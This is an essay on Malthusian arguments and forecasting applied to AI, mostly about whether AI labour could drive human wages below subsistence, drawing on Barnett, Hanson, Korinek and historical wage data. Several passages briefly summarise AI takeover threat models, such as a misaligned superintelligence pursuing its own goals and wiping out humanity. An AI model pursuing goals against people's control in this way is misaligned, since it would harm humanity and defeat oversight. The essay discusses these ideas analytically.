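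The lists can also make forecasts sound firmer than they were. Partridge says the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*, reported that copper, lead, zinc and tin would all run out before 2000. Palladium, which has no sympathy for the book, says it was presented as a model of how things might go. The same thing is already happening to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over. The forecasters had to explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. McKenzie has a point, though, that forecasters can't be proved wrong if they never say when they would abandon a forecast.

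The argument from failed pessimism is weaker against forecasts of extinction than against forecasts of mass unemployment. If a forecast of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived every time, whether the risks were tiny or large. Forecasts of famine or unemployment don't have this problem, because plenty of people would have lived to record those that came true.

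The optimists' best reply is to look for one mistake that all the forecasters make, which could matter more than a count of a hundred failures. Partridge uses the term "static mind" for the mistake of seeing what a change will remove and leaving out what people will put in its place. When cash machines arrived, people predicted the end of the bank teller. But the machines made branches cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the United States had more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Ehrlich likewise projected population growth forward but underestimated how much more food farmers would grow.

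Malthus fits this diagnosis only in part. He thought hard about how people respond to good and bad times, but he wrongly assumed that they would always respond in the same way. As people grew richer, they began having fewer children.

Some AI forecasts do extrapolate from past trends, and Partridge's criticism applies to forecasters who count the jobs AI could take and ignore the jobs it might create. It has less force against Yudkowsky's argument, as summarised by Palladium, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would by default wipe out humanity while pursuing its own goals, unless researchers align those goals with human ones on the first try. If AI progresses more slowly than forecast, the danger would come later, but the rest of the argument would be unaffected. To refute it, a critic has to show that such an AI would not have dangerous goals, or could not act on them, or that researchers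 would get more than one try.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote the Palladium essay, more or less agrees. He thinks the public is eager for stories of technological doom, and that AI forecasters, like their predecessors, jump from saying something is possible in principle to saying it will happen soon. But he also says that each forecast needs checking on its technical merits, and that technology's destructive power does grow over time.

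### Forecasting what nobody has built

Some sceptics think this kind of checking is impossible for a technology that does not exist yet. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to carry out to build one smarter than people, since anyone who knew would have done it already. She concludes that there is no rational basis for concern. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that her argument is not specific to AI and would rule out worrying about any future technology, and even forecasting economic growth, which depends on inventions nobody has made yet.

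Häggström's best example is the atomic bomb. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that nuclear weapons might be possible, six years before anyone had one. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was reasonable and the letter had no rational basis.

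Häggström is not answering Deutsch, and their views are closer than they may seem. Deutsch also accepts that nobody can know a discovery in advance, but he allows predictions that rest on good explanations, and the 1939 letter had one. Nobody knew how to build a bomb, but physicists could explain why one might work. For AI, then, it matters whether the case for danger is a good explanation or merely an extrapolation. Szilard's later career is a reason not to judge this by reputation. In 1950 he popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb that could poison the whole Earth with fallout, which Landau-Taylor considers baseless because weather spreads fallout too unevenly.

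Häggström and Deutsch disagree about trial and error. Häggström accepts that it has mostly served people well, because when an inventor dies in a plane crash, others learn from it and improve the design. But he thinks a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals might leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. Deutsch would rather speed up the growth of knowledge than slow it down, and he thinks drastic controls on technology are likely to lead to both totalitarianism and destruction. The escape from Malthus's world does not settle the disagreement, because it took generations of trial and error and no single failed experiment could have ended it.

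### How recent AI forecasts have done

The mass unemployment forecast from AI has not arrived so far. By Messer's figures, the US unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in May 2026 and 4.5 percent in August. Forecasts of what AI would be able to do seem to have been more accurate. Recht complains that the forecasters expect people to be impressed by how much they got right. He says they also got some things wrong, but he does not deny the successes. He explains them by saying that the forecasters took their scenarios from conversations with engineers and speeches by technology executives, whose companies then had the money to carry out their plans.

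Even if Recht is right about where the forecasts came from, their successes are evidence against dismissing fast AI progress as the usual hype. In 2023 McKenzie doubted that a superhuman AI was "anywhere close to being built", and that doubt is harder to defend now. The successes are much weaker evidence about harm. Someone can correctly predict that companies will build more capable systems without knowing how many workers those systems will replace, or what the systems would do if people lost control of them.

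## Would the escape last if AI could replace workers?

Living standards rose after 1800 because output grew faster than population, but workers shared in the gains only because production still needed them. A power loom was useless without people to run it, so employers had to compete for labour. The economist Anton Korinek thinks AI could end this. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, he argues that humans have been the bottleneck in production since the Industrial Revolution, and would stop being one if companies could produce labour as they produce machines. Technology created jobs while people were the bottleneck, he says, but no economic law requires it to.

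### How an AI could set the human wage

Suppose that an accountant earns $40 an hour and that an AI can do the same work equally well. Renting and powering the AI's hardware costs $5 an hour. Training it cost $100 million, but 100,000 copies share that cost and each works 5,000 hours, so training adds only 20 cents an hour. (These figures are purely illustrative.)

While there are few AIs, their owners can charge almost $40 and keep nearly $35 of it as profit. That profit gives companies a reason to build more hardware and run more copies. They undercut one another until the price is close to $5.20, and then no client will pay a human more for the same work. If the accountant needs $60 a day to live on, she can no longer earn it in eight hours at that price.

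| Stage | Cost of an AI per hour | Human wage per hour | Human pay for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $40 | $320 |
| A few AIs | $5.20 | just under $40 | just under $320 |
| Many AIs | $5.20 | $5.20 | $41.60 |
| Hardware costs half as much | $2.70 | $2.70 | $21.60 |

The example follows a rule that the economist Robin Hanson gave Gizmodo. When companies can make enough hardware quickly, the wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two workers to compete for the job. Hanson was talking about "ems", digital copies of human brains. His *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which ems do nearly all the work for near-subsistence wages, while biological humans live comfortably on the margins.

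Hanson calls this outcome Malthusian. In a passage Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson says that enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and that ems must not have organised to avoid competing with each other. Hanson also expects talented workers to stop earning extra, since the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. Caplan considers the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the last few centuries, but thinks it would finally hold for minds that people can copy like software.

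This would be worse for people who live on wages than the world Malthus described, where if wages fell too low, the number of workers shrank until wages recovered. If AIs do the same work, wages can stay below what a human needs, because an AI needs only hardware and power. Malthus's remedy of later marriage would fail too, because employers could fill any shortage of workers with copies of an AI.

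### Barnett's forecast

Barnett (2025) guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. His essay for the research group Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that people invent.

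Barnett starts from a standard formula for output, *Y* = *ALᵃKᵇ*, where *A* is technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

*w* = *aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ*

Since *a* is less than 1, more labour means a lower wage unless capital or technology grows too. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, leaving 0.1 for land, which is fixed in supply. If AIs multiply the workforce by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21 percent. If both grow a thousandfold, the wage halves, and doubling the level of technology would make up the loss.

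So wages are most likely to crash within a few decades if companies can build AIs much faster than everything else workers need. Barnett thinks this is plausible, because the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking. But he also thinks AI researchers could improve technology fast enough to keep wages up for many years.

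He argues that this cannot last in the longer run, because physics limits how good technology can get. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy become the limits, as land was before 1800. This is a good reason to think innovation must slow eventually, but it is little help in judging whether it will slow by 2125. His odds for this century depend much more on how quickly capital and technology grow relative to the number of AIs.

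### Could people still live well?

One common reply is that humans will keep doing some work. People may prefer a human nanny or priest, the law may require a human judge, and Barnett expects that for a while people won't trust AIs to manage companies. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that some work may be left to humans, but only work that the economy can grow without. Work left to humans will protect wages in general only if there is enough demand for it to employ everyone AI displaces. Otherwise, displaced workers will crowd into the remaining jobs and push pay down there too.

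A related reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In Restrepo's model, wages move towards what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. If the hardware that could replace the accountant can earn $60 an hour designing drugs, nobody will use it for accounts at $5.20, and the accountant can still charge $40. This protection lasts only while computing power is scarce. Barnett answers that comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to buy food.

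Others reply that AI will make goods cheaper, so a low wage will buy more. In the example above, the accountant could survive on $5.20 an hour if the cost of living fell by about 31 percent, but would need a fall of 87 percent to live as well as before. The reply therefore depends on the prices of necessities falling as fast as wages. This is more plausible for software than for food and housing, which require land that data centres and power plants may also need. Barnett's formula measures wages in goods, so it already allows for falling prices.

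The most promising reply is that people don't have to live on wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people vastly better off, because people also earn income from investments. They have an interest in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, is trying to automate work. But Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had come to a similar view, that machines would earn only their subsistence while humans could consume well above theirs.

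This reply depends on who owns the wealth. At a 5 percent return, someone would need savings of about $438,000 to live on $60 a day, and most people don't have that much. Returns might be much higher in a booming AI economy, but people with no savings would still depend on charity or the state. Korinek points out that today's tax systems assume that people earn wages, so governments would have to tax something else, such as capital or land. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, but admits that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Anyone who drew a blank in Malthus's lottery of life could not work their way out of poverty, because wages would be below subsistence.

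Nothing like this has happened yet. Low unemployment is a poor test of these forecasts because they are about pay, and the accountant in the example still has a job at $5.20 an hour. Korinek expects AI to raise wages until automation passes some threshold, after which wages would suddenly collapse, so healthy wages today would fit his account as well as an optimist's.

Wages stay well above subsistence even in fairly dramatic forecasts for the next few years. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published, AI makes US output 32 percent higher by 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations grows faster.

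### Engels' pause

Wages could also lag behind output for decades without collapsing. People who worry about this often cite the early Industrial Revolution. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as that period was ending.

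Allen thinks the new technology caused the pause. It made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the mid-nineteenth. Capitalists saved and invested much of this profit. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise in line with productivity.

Other historians have revised the estimates of both wages and output. Clark estimated that wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would make workers the winners, but Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Crafts, in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers bought, such as food, became more expensive relative to the things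 they made. The cost of labour to employers then rose with productivity, even though workers' buying power rose less. ITIF (2020) reports Crafts's figures as a 12 percent rise in wages and a 16 percent rise in output per worker between 1770 and 1820. That gap is much smaller than Allen's, but his period stops twenty years earlier than Allen's.

Population growth may explain much of the pause. Crafts and Mills, in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that England's population could grow by only 0.4 percent a year before 1760 without lowering wages, and by 1.5 percent afterwards. Population happened to surge just as this limit rose, and they attribute most of the slow wage growth to the surge. They find that an earlier surge would have had a catastrophic effect on wages. On this view, Malthus was partly right about his own lifetime, because population growth did hold wages down and new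 technology only just offset it.

In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, attacked the use of this history as a warning about AI. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* replied to James Pethokoukis, a generally optimistic commentator who had brought up the pause in the Washington Post. ITIF calls the story of a fifty-year wait for higher wages "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". It blames hard times on war debt and bad harvests, and argues that productivity grew too slowly to leave owners much to capture.

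ITIF is right that historians dispute the pause, but its evidence is weaker than it sounds. It relies on two studies without saying who wrote them. Lindert and Williamson's *English Workers' Living Standards During the Industrial Revolution* (1983) found large gains after 1820, which is compatible with stagnation before then. It is also fifteen years older than the wage series Allen used, which comes from Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). The other study, by Crafts, supports ITIF on labour's share but also found that real wages grew more slowly than output. According to Econlib, the remaining dispute is about when living standards began to rise. Optimists say the 1810s or 1820s, if not earlier, and pessimists say the 1840s or 1850s.

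For AI, the reason the pause ended matters more than its length. In Allen's account, wages caught up because investment gave workers more machines, and those machines still needed workers. If investors can buy AI workers instead, more investment may not raise human wages. The population explanation is no more reassuring, because a workforce growing by 1.5 percent a year takes about 47 years to double, whereas by Barnett's account computing power doubles every few years.

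### More people, more ideas

Forecasts that AI will make growth explode also draw on Malthus. He argued that better technology supports more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added that more people produce more technology, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use the result.

The two claims together make growth accelerate. In Kremer's simplest model, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. In a Malthusian world, population grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of better technology on income, so population's growth rate is also proportional to its size. If population takes 100 years to double the first time, it takes 50 years the second time and 25 the third. The intervals keep halving and add up to 200 years, at which point the model's population is infinite.

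Real populations followed this pattern for a surprisingly long time. By Kremer's figures, world population was 900 million in 1800 and growing by 0.58 percent a year. By 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2 percent a year, so both the population and its growth rate had risen by a factor of about three and a half.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had already fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their formula was

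*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

where *N* is world population and *t* is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in late 2026, and they gave the date of infinite population as Friday, 13 November. They agreed with the optimists that technology would keep feeding everyone. Our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they wrote, but would be "squeezed to death". Kremer presumes they were joking about the date, but the curve fitted the data well, with a typical error of about 7 percent.

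| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

For thirty years, the real population was ahead of the formula. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By then the forecast was already failing, because the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. For October 2026, a month before the supposed doomsday, the formula gave about 2 trillion people. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the actual number at around 8.3 billion.

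Kremer's fuller model explains why the forecast by von Foerster and colleagues failed. They had fitted the acceleration in population growth without modelling what might stop it. Human populations can grow only so fast, so technology eventually grew faster than population and incomes rose. Richer people then had fewer children, and new ideas no longer led to faster population growth.

AI could repair the loop by letting people turn money into researchers, as Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960*. Higher output would pay for more hardware, the hardware would run more AI researchers, and their ideas would raise output again, without anyone needing to have more children. The loop could accelerate even if ideas became harder to find. Kremer considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, and population growth still speeds up, though less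 sharply.

Something else may break this loop, as falling births broke the last one. AI researchers may have to wait for experiments, chip factories or power stations. A curve fitted to past growth in computing would leave out these limits, just as the 1960 formula left out falling births. Forecasters who expect an explosion need to show that none of these limits will hold growth back, because a good fit so far doesn't rule them out.

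Explosive growth would not necessarily raise wages either. In Kremer's model, incomes rose because technology improved faster than the human population grew, which was never much more than 2 percent a year. If companies can copy AI workers as fast as they can build hardware, the number of workers might keep up with technology however fast it improves. Output could then explode while an hour's work still paid little more than the cost of running an AI for an hour.
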